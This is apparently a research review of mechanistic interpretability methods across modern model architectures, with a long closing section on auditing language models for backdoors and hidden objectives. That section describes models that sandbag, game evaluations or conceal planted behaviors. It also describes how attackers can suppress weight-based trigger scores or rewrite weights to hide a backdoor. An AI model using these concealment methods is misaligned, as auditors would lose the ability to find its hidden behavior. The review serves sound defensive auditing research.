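VPD was close to chance on the two larger models, even when Cao and colleagues ignored low importance values. When they removed the parts that most affected chosen features in Qwen-3-8B, ASPD's edits were 6.7 times as well targeted as random ones, while VPD's were no better than random. These tests may understate what VPD can do, because they evaluate a competing method and use single matrices. Cao and colleagues also used the same loss settings for VPD on all three models, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues say that the penalty on importance usually needs adjusting for each new model.

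ASPD's better scores come from relying more on activations. It learns features from the residual stream and uses each as an on-off switch for one part. It trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's output on ordinary text, and drops the requirement that unneeded parts be removable in any combination. The resulting parts are easier to interpret at scale, but they describe how the matrix behaves on typical inputs and no longer have to sum to its weights.

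Bushnaq and colleagues list small scale and limited robustness among VPD's shortcomings. They also lack a principled measure of how simple a part is, and at least one part in the "princess" circuit responds to unrelated things. Importance is nearly all-or-nothing, although real effects vary in size. Their method for grouping parts ignores connections between token positions, so it could separate the query and key sides of an induction head. They have examined only a few of the model's behaviors.

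### Other architectures

Any weight matrix can be split into parts, and in that sense Bushnaq and colleagues are right that parameter decomposition can readily be applied to any architecture. But even a useful split leaves some dependence on the input.

If a gated MLP were decomposed, for example, the parts would have fixed reading directions, but how a gate part and an input part combine would still depend on everything else that reaches the neuron's nonlinearity. Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study such interactions in ungated MLPs. For their circuit diagrams, they measure the influence between parts with gradients on one prompt, and they stress that this does not specify the computation. The closest thing to a test on a gated MLP is Cao and colleagues' work on a Gemma matrix, where VPD scored no better than chance.

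Query-key normalization would also make attention harder to analyze, because the contributions from pairs of parts would no longer simply add up to the score.

None of the three 2026 studies tests expert routing or state-space layers. In a mixture-of-experts model, a part belonging to an unselected expert has no effect, so the network that predicts importance would have to learn much of what the router does. Removing parts from earlier layers could also switch a token to a different expert, which might make it harder to find parts that can be removed in any combination.

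For a Mamba layer, splitting the read weights $W_C$ and the write weights $W_B$ would give each pair of parts the strength

$$u_c^\top\,\mathrm{diag}\big(e^{-a_m\tau}\big)\,u'_{d} .$$

This is a fixed curve, like the one for rotary attention, but it depends on the elapsed time $\tau$, which an analyst can usually find only by running the model.

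## Which mechanistic questions can be answered by running the model?

The weights leave offsets, gate readings, expert choices and elapsed times open, but running the model on a text gives each one a definite value. Each indexed family therefore reduces to the members that the model used. The resulting answer describes only what happened on that text.

An input-output test measures only the model's outputs. If a model repeats a name correctly in 98 of 100 prompts, the score shows that it has some way of finding the name, but not which heads it uses. To answer a mechanistic question, researchers also record activations, or change them and measure how the output changes.

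### Measuring and changing activations

A recorded attention pattern or neuron activation shows what a component did, but the output may not depend on it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that a classifier can read a concept from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that concept.

Ablation tests whether a model's output depends on a component by removing that component's contribution. Researchers replace its activation with zero, with its average over many texts, or with its value on another input, and the choice can change the conclusion. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example with 12 gated MLP neurons in Qwen3-0.6B. Setting them to zero cut the margin between the right and wrong answers to questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had little effect. But replacing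 the 12 neurons' activations with those from a different capital question changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The zero ablation therefore shows that the answers depend on this constant signal, but it isn't evidence that the neurons store facts about particular capitals.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which uses a clean prompt and a corrupted one that lacks the information the task needs. Copying a component's corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the model needs that component. Copying its clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether the component is enough to restore the answer. The two tests can give different results. If two heads each carry the name needed for the answer, corrupting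 one may not change the answer, while restoring either one brings it back.

Transcoders, which imitate MLP layers, let researchers trace a whole prompt at once. Researchers replace the MLPs with transcoders and add an error term that corrects the difference in output on that prompt (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026). They also freeze the attention patterns and normalization divisors, as in *Circuit Tracing*. A feature's direct effect on a later one is then its activation on that prompt times a fixed virtual weight (*Circuit Insights*). This method does not explain the frozen attention patterns.

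Transcoder features can vary between training runs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* finds that many features closely match a single gated neuron, if each neuron is counted as two features, one for positive activations and one for negative. In late layers, the matching features account for about half or more of all feature activations. The paper also argues that only these features recur reliably across runs, but its counts support this better for small transcoders. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, about 78% of the features that recurred in a second run matched a neuron, compared with 48% in a transcoder with a million.

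### Behavioral replacements for weight-based questions

| Weight-based question | Behavioral replacement | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|
| Does this head match a token to its earlier copy? | How often does it attend there? | On repeated random sequences |
| What does this head copy? | Which logits change when we replace its output? | On these prompts, with this replacement |
| What does this gated neuron write when it fires? | How often does it write in each of its two directions? | In this body of text |
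| Which pairs of features make this MLP layer write in direction $u$? | Which features contributed to $u$? | On this prompt, with these transcoders |
| Which inputs does the router send to this expert? | Which features predict that a token will reach it? | For tokens in this body of text |
| Does this expert feed a later one? | When both run, does removing the first change what the second writes? | On texts that reach both experts |
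| How long does this recurrent channel keep a memory? | How much of a stored value is left at a later token? | For these intervening tokens |
| What does this recurrent state store? | Does the answer change if we swap in the state from another prompt? | For this task and position |

In a mixture-of-experts model, a test of an expert may show no effect only because the router sent it none of the test text. Changing an earlier component can also change which experts the router picks, so the result can mix the component's direct effect with the effect of rerouting.

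### Why did a head attend to this token?

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, introduced QK attributions to explain the attention patterns that transcoder methods freeze. They use sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features. If feature $f$ has direction $d_f$ and activation $a_f(i)$ at position $i$, the attention score is

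$$s_{ij}=\sum_{f,g}a_f(i)\,a_g(j)\;\big(d_f^\top W_{QK}\,d_g\big)+\text{bias and error terms}.$$

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) makes the same split. The number in brackets is fixed for each pair of features once the autoencoder is trained, and the activations determine how much each pair contributes on a given prompt.

In one test case, Claude 3.5 Haiku reads a sentence about enjoying visits to Aunt Sally, then a second sentence that breaks off after the word "Aunt", and predicts "Sally" as the next word. Earlier tracing showed only that the model copied the name from the first "Sally". QK attributions showed that the heads responsible attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. In the attention-only models of Elhage and colleagues, induction heads instead attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one.

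To test the explanation, Kamath and colleagues chose the 3% to 10% of heads most involved. They removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the "Sally" token, but only where these heads compute their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead.

Another prompt gave 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C for the year World War II ended. The heads that carried "B" to the answer attended to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues weakened this feature on option B and strengthened it on A or C, and report that the results supported this mechanism. They could not trace how the model computes the feature because error terms obscured its inputs from other tokens.

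In a third case, some heads responded to statements that fit, such as a banana being yellow, and others to statements that didn't. Here the weights supported the behavioral evidence, as the eigenvalues of the query-key matrices tended to be positive for the first kind of head and negative for the second.

The method explains one attention score at a time, but the attention a position receives depends on its score relative to the scores at other positions. The method can also produce long lists of contributing heads. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further to make its attention sparser, which cut the number of heads needed to account for 90% of an average connection between features by a factor of 3.4.

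Kamath and colleagues describe their method for attention without rotary embeddings. They note that rotation makes the query and key maps depend on position, so scores reflect positional information that is not in the residual stream, but they expect the basic approach to extend to all common designs. In the notation used here, $W_{QK}(\delta)$ would replace $W_{QK}$. The offset $\delta$ is known on a recorded prompt, so the score still splits exactly into contributions from pairs, but each contribution depends on $\delta$. In a one-plane head that turns 1 radian per token and has identical query and key weights, a pair that adds 6 to the score at offset 0 would subtract 2.5 at offset 2. Kamath and colleagues left position out of the "Aunt Sally" analysis, although it could matter in a text with several aunts.

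### How much do circuits differ between prompts?

Franco and colleagues trace a separate circuit for every prompt, using the rewriting that keeps one query-key matrix per rotary head. Their method, ACC++, starts from a head that attends to a particular token. It splits the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components, and each output into parts along the singular directions of the query-key matrix. It then removes the most influential parts until the calculated attention falls below a threshold. The removed parts are the signals that caused the attention, and the method repeats the process for the heads that produced them. It does not trace further back through MLPs.

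One test of ACC++ used the task of identifying the recipient in a sentence with two names. For example, if Mary and John go shopping and John gives something away, the answer is "Mary". Half the prompts named the recipient first and half second, and there were 15 wordings. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits split cleanly into two clusters by name order, with no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed more and smaller clusters by wording. Pythia uses rotary embeddings and GPT-2 does not, but the models also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show whether position encoding matters.

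The two GPT-2 clusters share a head that moves the recipient's name to the output, but it receives very different signals in each. When the recipient comes second, four earlier heads mark that name as the "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient comes first, this cue would point to the wrong name, and the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. The answer to "what does this head respond to?" therefore differs between two versions of one task, although the head's weights are the same.

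A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, and their reliability varies with the model the signals come from. In a statistical test of whether a description fits a signal's strongest examples better than random text, 63% of signals passed in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

### Do rotary embeddings interfere with retrieval heads?

Retrieval heads find a specific piece of information far back in a text. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) points out an apparent conflict with rotary embeddings, because these heads should attend to relevant tokens at any distance, but rotation makes attention scores depend on distance. The weights alone can't resolve this, because a head may not rely on the planes that rotate quickly.

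In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) hid a random passphrase in long passages from books and asked models to recall it. A head counted as a retrieval head if it often attended most strongly to the passphrase when the model was about to answer. In OLMo-2-7B, disabling all 87 retrieval heads cut accuracy from 100% to zero, while disabling 87 other heads had no effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, disabling 58 retrieval heads cut accuracy to 58%.

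Bayram then tested which planes these heads need by setting some of the 128 dimensions to zero in OLMo-2's 30 strongest retrieval heads.

| Dimensions zeroed per head | Accuracy, slowest dimensions zeroed | Accuracy, random dimensions zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.5% | 100% |
| 16 | 88.5% | 100% |
| 32 | 17.5% | 98% |
| 48 | 11.5% | 87% |
| 64 | 7% | 37.5% |

Zeroing the 16 fastest dimensions had no effect, and neither did zeroing the 16 slowest in other heads from the same layers. In all five models tested, zeroing slow dimensions in about half of the retrieval heads reduced accuracy. This is good evidence that retrieval heads in models with rotary embeddings rely on slow planes. Bayram attributes the effect to long-range position, but Barbero and colleagues suspect that slow planes match meaning. Zeroing a plane removes both functions, so the experiment cannot distinguish them.

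Earlier work had estimated each dimension's usefulness from the size of its query weights. That estimate failed here, since zeroing the 16 dimensions with the largest weights left accuracy at 100%. The measure is also ambiguous in a rotary head without query-key normalization, because scaling a plane's query weights up and its key weights down by the same factor changes the measure but not the attention scores.

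Bayram also asked whether a larger rotary base, which slows the planes' rotation, prevents retrieval heads from forming. The model with a base of 10,000 had 42 retrieval heads, two with a base of 500,000 had 47 and 87, and one with a base of 1,000,000 had 59. None of the models with larger bases had fewer retrieval heads than the first, but the models also differ in training data and other respects, so Bayram treats the result as only suggestive. All four use rotary embeddings, so comparing them can't show how many retrieval heads would form without rotary embeddings.

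### From tested inputs to new ones

Yavuz also studied questions that take two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the activations they had on a prompt that asked only for the first step. Across three models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", on 28 of 32 questions. The same neurons had similar effects when Yavuz rephrased the question, but much weaker effects on other two-step questions. Yavuz therefore found neurons that matter for one question, not a general mechanism for two-step reasoning.

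An intervention can also miss a real effect by changing too few components. When Bayram zeroed slow dimensions in 30 of Mistral-7B's 97 retrieval heads, accuracy fell by half a percentage point. Zeroing them in all 97 heads lowered it by 69 points.

### When other components compensate

After an ablation, other components may make up for the loss, so the ablated component can matter more than the test suggests. Kamath and colleagues suspect this is why they had to intervene on so many heads in the "Aunt Sally" case. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads to produce the same effect.

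Compensation looks like a backup that switches on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components were already working against the removed signal. They studied four models that judge statements as true or false, and varied the signal from the one or two neurons that carry much of the verdict. With $\lambda=1$ for the normal signal, 0 for a neutral one and $-1$ for its opposite, a later component's contribution to the correct verdict was close to

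$$E(\lambda)=b+\gamma\lambda .$$

Suppose $b=1$ and $\gamma=-3$. The component contributes $-2$ normally and $+1$ when the signal is neutral, so an ablation makes it look like a backup even though it follows the same rule throughout. Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 components chosen because they write words related to truth or falsity. Of these, 52 opposed the signal, 16 reinforced it, and the rest showed no reliable effect.

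The weights partly predict the size of this response. Ahmad and colleagues measured how well the main neurons' output vectors align with the directions each later component reads. Within each model, this alignment had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with the size of $\gamma$. But the alignment doesn't predict the sign of $\gamma$, and it predicts the component's normal contribution about as well.

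It also covers only direct connections. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that the backup response in Pythia-410M grew as the researchers removed ten retrieval heads one at a time. Cutting only the direct connections from retrieval heads to selected backup heads did not reproduce the response, so the response seems to depend on indirect paths as well.

### Several circuits for one behavior

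Even on fixed inputs, a behavior may have more than one valid explanation. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. The smallest subset that changed the answer ranged from one to eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed it on their own.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) exhaustively searched a much smaller network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, that computed XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). They found 85 circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly, with an average of 536 ways to assign logic gates to each circuit's neurons. Making the network learn several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, so these counts may not carry over to language models. But the network had no attention, gating, routing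 or recurrence, so newer architectures did not create the problem of multiple explanations.

This ambiguity arises within a single set of weights, unlike the one from reparameterization, so switching to a quantity that is the same in all equivalent versions of the model doesn't help.

Circuits that look different may still do the same job. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits had different connections, but those extracted with tokens of one frequency generally worked on tokens of other frequencies too. In models above 70 million parameters, the connections shared across most frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect different mechanisms, the researchers trained small models to use two different ones, and the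 tests detected the difference.

The results in *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) are less reassuring. Mahale searched for the circuit that identifies the recipient in GPT-2 Small, using thousands of combinations of published settings. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, and their behavior was almost uncorrelated. Mahale then summarized each circuit in a short statement about which layers perform the computation and how widely it is spread. These statements disagreed for 73% of pairs, and the two most common ones located the computation in early and late layers respectively.

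Both results can hold, because Makou and colleagues varied the tokens but kept the discovery method, while Mahale varied the method. About a third of Mahale's circuits also had only ten of 32,491 connections, which may be too few to perform the task. Even when Mahale compared circuits of equal size and considered only which layers were involved, 27% of pairs disagreed.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

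Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that, from a pragmatic view, several explanations may be acceptable if each helps people predict or control the model. For example, an engineer who wants to change "Scar" to "Simba" can use any subset of neurons that makes the change.

Another reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one circuit in their networks, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

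*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) accepts that realists may be right that a network implements one particular algorithm, whatever our tests can distinguish, but points out that they still need evidence that singles it out. The paper separates two causes of ambiguity. If the evidence is too weak to choose between explanations, researchers can restrict which explanations they allow. If the model has several pathways that would each be enough to produce the behavior, they need more varied interventions to distinguish them. When ambiguity remains, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit.

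The pragmatic reply is strongest for inputs that researchers have tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also warns that explanations that fit the same data equally well can make very different predictions about new data. When they do, choosing among them matters even to someone who cares only about prediction.

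## What do auditors lose without weight-based answers?

An auditor has to judge whether a model has an important property, such as a hidden objective or a backdoor, using whatever access the developer grants. A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which may be a rare phrase or a whole topic. Running the model can reveal a backdoor, but usually only if someone finds an input that triggers it.

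A weight-based answer would not depend on the choice of test prompts. It could cover inputs that nobody tried, and at best it would amount to a proof. Other people could recompute it from the same weights file. A model that behaves well only during tests could not influence it, because nobody would be running the model.

### How many prompts does it take to meet a trigger?

Suppose a fraction $p$ of prompts contain the trigger, and the auditor tests $n$ prompts drawn at random. All of them miss the trigger with probability $(1-p)^n$, so a 95% chance of at least one hit requires

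$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\ \approx\ \frac{3}{p}.$$

| Trigger | Share of prompts | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| A common topic | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| A less common topic | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| A rare situation | 1 in a million | 3.0 million |
| A particular two-token opening | 1 in 2.4 billion | 7.2 billion |
| A particular four-token opening | 1 in $5.8\times10^{18}$ | $1.7\times10^{19}$ |

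The last two rows assume that prompts begin with random tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152. The four-token case matches the length of "Quartz ledger:", a trigger that Khilar planted in a small model in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026). At a million prompts per second, random testing would need about 550,000 years to find it.

Triggers that work only some of the time take longer to find. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained a model to mention whales when a prompt concerns classical music, and it did so on 79% of new classical music prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is about classical music, the auditor needs 3,791 prompts, compared with 2,995 if the trigger always worked, and still has to recognize that mentioning whales is unusual.

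The same formula limits what an auditor can conclude from a clean result. If 3,000 random prompts produce no bad behavior, the auditor can be 95% confident that it occurs on fewer than about one prompt in 1,000, but only for prompts like the ones tested.

A directed search can do far better than random testing. Khilar cites a scanner that runs the suspect model and looks for inputs that take over its attention. The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms.

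### Reading a trigger from what fine-tuning changed

An auditor often has a trusted base model and a version that someone else has trained further. Subtracting the base model's weights from the later version's gives a difference $\Delta W$ for each weight matrix, and together these differences contain everything the extra training did.

Khilar uses these differences, $\Delta W$, to look for the trigger. If fine-tuning taught the model to detect a token, the early-layer matrices that read the residual stream should have changed in a way that affects that token unusually strongly. So Khilar runs the trusted base model to get each token's typical vector $x$ at each layer, and measures the length of $\Delta W\,x$.

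The raw lengths are misleading because every fine-tune of the same base model tends to amplify the same directions. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, largely the same tokens stood out, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how many standard deviations each token's length is above its average across several clean fine-tunes. If "ledger" had a length of 5 in the suspect model, and its length in clean models had an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, it would score 6.

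For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-scoring word or word piece was part of the trigger. Khilar fixed the scoring method before building the triggers and never ran the suspect models. The method worked equally well on both architectures, which differ in normalization and attention layout. It can name a trigger that nobody had guessed, which random testing can't do.

However, none of the models had more than 0.5 billion parameters, and the trigger appeared in an eighth of the training examples. The score also does not track the backdoor's mechanism, since the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts after Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value. An attacker who knew the scoring method could suppress the score during training, which cut recovery from two out of two to zero without weakening the backdoor. A high score therefore gives the auditor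 a phrase to test, but a clean scan is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

### Comparing weights, activations and outputs

Zhong and Raghunathan's *Watch the Weights* (2025) looks for the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights most, and flags any input whose activations line up with them unusually well. Khilar reports that this method flags 56% to 100% of backdoor prompts with at most 1% false alarms. As a monitor, the method catches a trigger only when somebody uses it. Zhong and Raghunathan also analyzed already-public commercial models and found signs of what their developers had trained them for, including mathematics, emoji use and writing prompts for an image generator. They suggest that auditors could use the method on new models before deployment.

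Petrowitsch and colleagues turn such directions into lists of tokens, using a matrix that estimates how a direction in a middle layer affects the final layer on average. They compute the matrix by running the base model on ordinary text. They compared this method with others that look for differences in the two models' activations or output probabilities on ordinary text. The test case was a backdoor that makes the model mention whales after a trigger phrase. The table shows how high each method ranked a whale-related word out of 72,558 tokens.

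| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to leave no trace on ordinary text | Same function, rewritten weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 |
| Activations | 2 | 368 | 2 |
| Output probabilities | 1 | 8,582 | 1 |

The weight method ranked a target word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, covering five backdoors. The models were versions of Qwen3.5-4B, which has gated MLPs and linear-attention layers. These features didn't prevent the analysis because it uses only the matrices that write to the residual stream, which are fixed regardless of any gating or recurrence before them.

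In the last column, rewriting the weights nearly hid the backdoor even though the function stayed the same, so the question fails the second requirement for being well-posed. With bilinear MLPs, an auditor could avoid this by comparing symmetric tensors instead of raw weights. A SwiGLU layer has no such tensor, though an auditor might be able to undo some of the rewriting by first matching neurons between the two models.

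The results also depend on knowing what to look for. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the target words in advance, which a real auditor could not do. For one version of a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, the method ranked refusal words just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts without the backdoor. The ranking therefore showed that fine-tuning had changed how the model refuses, but not that a trigger switches refusal off. The backdoor examples also made up 20% to 50% of the training data, and with a smaller share, the backdoor's effect might be hard to distinguish from legitimate changes.

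Anyone with both sets of weights can repeat the subtraction and get the same result. This is an advantage over learned decompositions, whose parts can differ between training runs. But a behavioral test is also repeatable if the auditor records the prompts, settings and software, so repeatability is a smaller benefit than coverage.

### Models that behave differently when tested

Some models can tell when they are being evaluated and change their behavior. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), a report based on interviews with 25 experts, calls this evaluation gaming and finds that it already threatens the validity of some alignment audits. Other behavioral evidence is weakening too. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are declining.

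Auditors can get weight-based answers by multiplying stored matrices without running the model, so the model has no opportunity to recognize a test. Most of what researchers call white-box methods lack this advantage. They usually record activations while the model runs on some input, and the model may recognize that input as a test.

The advantage also depends on auditing the right weights. A developer could deploy a different version from the one it submitted, so the auditor needs a way to check that the two match. Taylor warns that future systems might keep updating their weights between sessions or store memories as vectors instead of text. An audit of the weights would go out of date in the first case and miss the memories stored outside the weights in the second.

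### Proofs from a mechanistic explanation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used an understanding of a model's weights to prove how accurate the model is over all its inputs. They trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. Each model had one attention head and learned position vectors, with no MLP or normalization.

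The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Its attention grows about 3.4 times for each increase of 1. Position has almost no effect.

The simplest proof runs the model on all $64^4$ inputs, or about 16.8 million. It gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%, and takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. A shorter proof uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted average. For example, the model must be right on the input 5, 9, 40, 12 if it is right on every input that contains only 40, the final 12 and copies of one of the other numbers. Checking these simpler inputs takes about $2^{25}$ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. A still shorter proof, with $2^{21}$ operations, guarantees only 70%.

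A compact proof's guarantee holds even if the explanation used to build it is wrong, so an auditor could accept a proof from a developer without trusting the developer's account of the model. A poor explanation does lower the bound that the proof establishes, which is why *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade mechanistic explanations.

But auditors can learn little about rare triggers from a bound on average accuracy. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy leaves about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs unproved, and a backdoor could affect any of them. To rule out a backdoor, a proof would have to cover every input or identify the exceptions.

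The method also scales poorly to larger models. A proof treats whatever the explanation leaves out as noise, and has to assume that the noise combines in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified the embedding, query and key matrices of a model with one attention head, the worst-case error of the matrices' product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound became useless.

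Newer architectures would add to the difficulty. The proof that checks the simpler inputs computes five fixed matrices once and reuses them for every input. With rotary embeddings, it would need a query-key matrix for every offset, which means only four for inputs of four numbers but far more for long texts. In a SwiGLU layer, the strength of each neuron's interaction depends on its gate reading, so the proof would have to allow for every strength that some input could produce. An ordinary ReLU layer would also break the argument about weighted averages, so gating isn't the only obstacle. (Somani's solver-checked proof involved a larger model, but only a fixed list of prompts.)

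### Backdoors that nobody can find efficiently

Audits also have theoretical limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how to use a digital signature scheme to add a backdoor to any model. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid signature, which is easy to check but practically impossible to forge, so no efficient test based on queries alone can tell the backdoored model from a clean one.

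For certain networks, having the weights does not help an auditor detect a backdoor. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that the backdoor is undetectable even to an auditor who sees every parameter and the training data, as long as a particular mathematical problem is hard to solve. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to language models.

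A random Fourier feature network is among the simplest neural networks. It passes its input through a layer of random waves and takes a weighted sum of the results. It has no attention, gating, routing or recurrence, so every matrix in it is fixed. Its weights can still contain a hidden backdoor, so a readable architecture does not guarantee that an auditor can find one.

Khilar points out that these results assume an attacker who constructs the weights. An attacker who can only supply poisoned training data has less control. Khilar cites an argument that any trigger a model can learn through training is also simple enough to reconstruct from the weights. An auditor's chance of finding a backdoor therefore depends partly on how the developer produced the weights, and training records might provide evidence about that.

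### Which tools worked in auditing exercises?

Researchers test auditing methods by planting a behavior in a model and asking someone else to find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's interests, and further training taught the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model with one tool at a time and then made ten guesses.

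With only ordinary chat, the agent found the behavior in 35.5% of runs. The best three tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, and raised success to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Tools that read or change activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest kind of model, but made the agent slightly less successful on models with the stronger training against confession.

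In one case, a behavioral tool found a hidden condition that the activation tools had missed. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The behavioral tool makes the model write the user's next message. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent tested how it treated them. With this tool, the agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Finding it with random prompts might have taken far longer.

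An activation tool can also provide a useful lead. Sparse autoencoder features about government and regulation helped the agent find a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 of 16, but with two of the prompt-writing tools it found the bias in 15 of 16. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often failed to use good evidence. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might use the same tools better.

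Nobody in this comparison tried to read the weights directly. All 56 models also share one architecture, so the results can't show whether a different design would have made auditing easier.

Querying a model is not always enough to audit it. In a 2025 exercise, the UK AI Security Institute tested ten ways to detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability. Sheshadri and colleagues report that auditors who could only query the models failed to identify the ones that were sandbagging.

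Auditors can also use weights without interpreting them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that briefly retraining a limited set of parameters worked on all seven AuditBench models that reliably showed their planted behavior, after six others were screened out because they did not. *WaXup* (2026) trains models to describe their own hidden behaviors, and raised the rate at which they did so by 3.7 to 7.3 percentage points in three of the four AuditBench groups. Both methods need access to the weights to change the model, but the evidence they provide comes from its behavior.

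All of these exercises used planted behaviors. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool's benefits carry over to behaviors that arise naturally.

### Did auditors ever have these answers to lose?

Auditors arguably lose little, because nobody has read the weights of a large model well enough to certify it. Khilar cites a weight-based detector of poisoned fine-tunes that was perfect at 1.5 billion parameters but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion (guessing would score 0.5). Researchers have demonstrated compact proofs on one-layer models. Turner and colleagues built a one-layer language model to be easy to read, but most of its virtual weights still did nothing useful.

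Architecture limits what auditors could ever learn from a model's weights. Better tools might one day separate useful weights from interference, but no tool can extract a single query-key matrix from a fully rotary head or a single interaction matrix from a SwiGLU layer. A developer who chooses these designs rules out some answers in advance. Alternatives such as bilinear MLPs and partly unrotated heads have had only small drawbacks in the models researchers have tried, so developers don't have to make that choice.

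How much auditors lose depends on what they want to know. "What did fine-tuning change?" still seems answerable in modern architectures, since Petrowitsch and colleagues could answer it in a model with gating and linear attention, although expert routing remains untested.

That question requires a trusted reference model, however. An auditor of a new frontier model may not have one, and any objective the model learned before the earliest available checkpoint would cancel out in the subtraction. The auditor then has to ask what the weights do on their own, for example whether any input could make a head attend to a particular token. Rotation, gating, routing and recurrence turn each such question into a family of questions. The objection is right about these questions at present, although the reply is also right that simpler architectures would keep more options open.

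### What can an auditor ask for?

Legal access rules cover only part of what an auditor would need. Developers can use the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, though they may do so in other ways. According to the European Commission, the Code's Transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model, and its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

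An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, says that developers who sign the safety chapter must have independent outside evaluators test their models, unless they can show that the model is as safe as one that already complies or that they could not find a qualified evaluator. The Commission has stronger powers. From August 2, 2026, it can request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

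A right to evaluate a model could mean anything from sending it prompts to holding a copy of its weights, so an auditor should ask for specific items.

| Request | What the auditor learns | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration: layer types, rotation speeds, gate function, experts per token | Which weight-based questions have a single answer, and how large each family is | What training put into the weights |
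| Routing logs | Which experts, and which pairs of experts, the test text reached | What the unreached combinations do |
| Activations, including divisors, gate readings and step sizes | Which member of each family the model used on a given prompt | Other prompts |
| Weights, with an earlier checkpoint | What training changed, and how the model responds to retraining | Changes that someone has disguised |
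| A cryptographic fingerprint of the deployed weights | Whether users get the model that the auditor examined | How the model behaves |

The configuration is the easiest of these to provide, because it is about a page long and reveals nothing about the values of the weights. Yet developers of closed models rarely publish it.

Routing logs would make behavioral testing more efficient. If they showed that the test prompts had reached only 200,000 of the 282,624 expert pairs in gpt-oss-20b, the auditor would know which pairs to target next.

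Handing over weights creates a risk of theft, which gives developers a reason to refuse. They could instead run the auditor's code on their own machines and return the results. The auditor could then calculate rotary families, compare checkpoints and record activations without holding a copy of the model, but would need some assurance that the developer had used the right weights.
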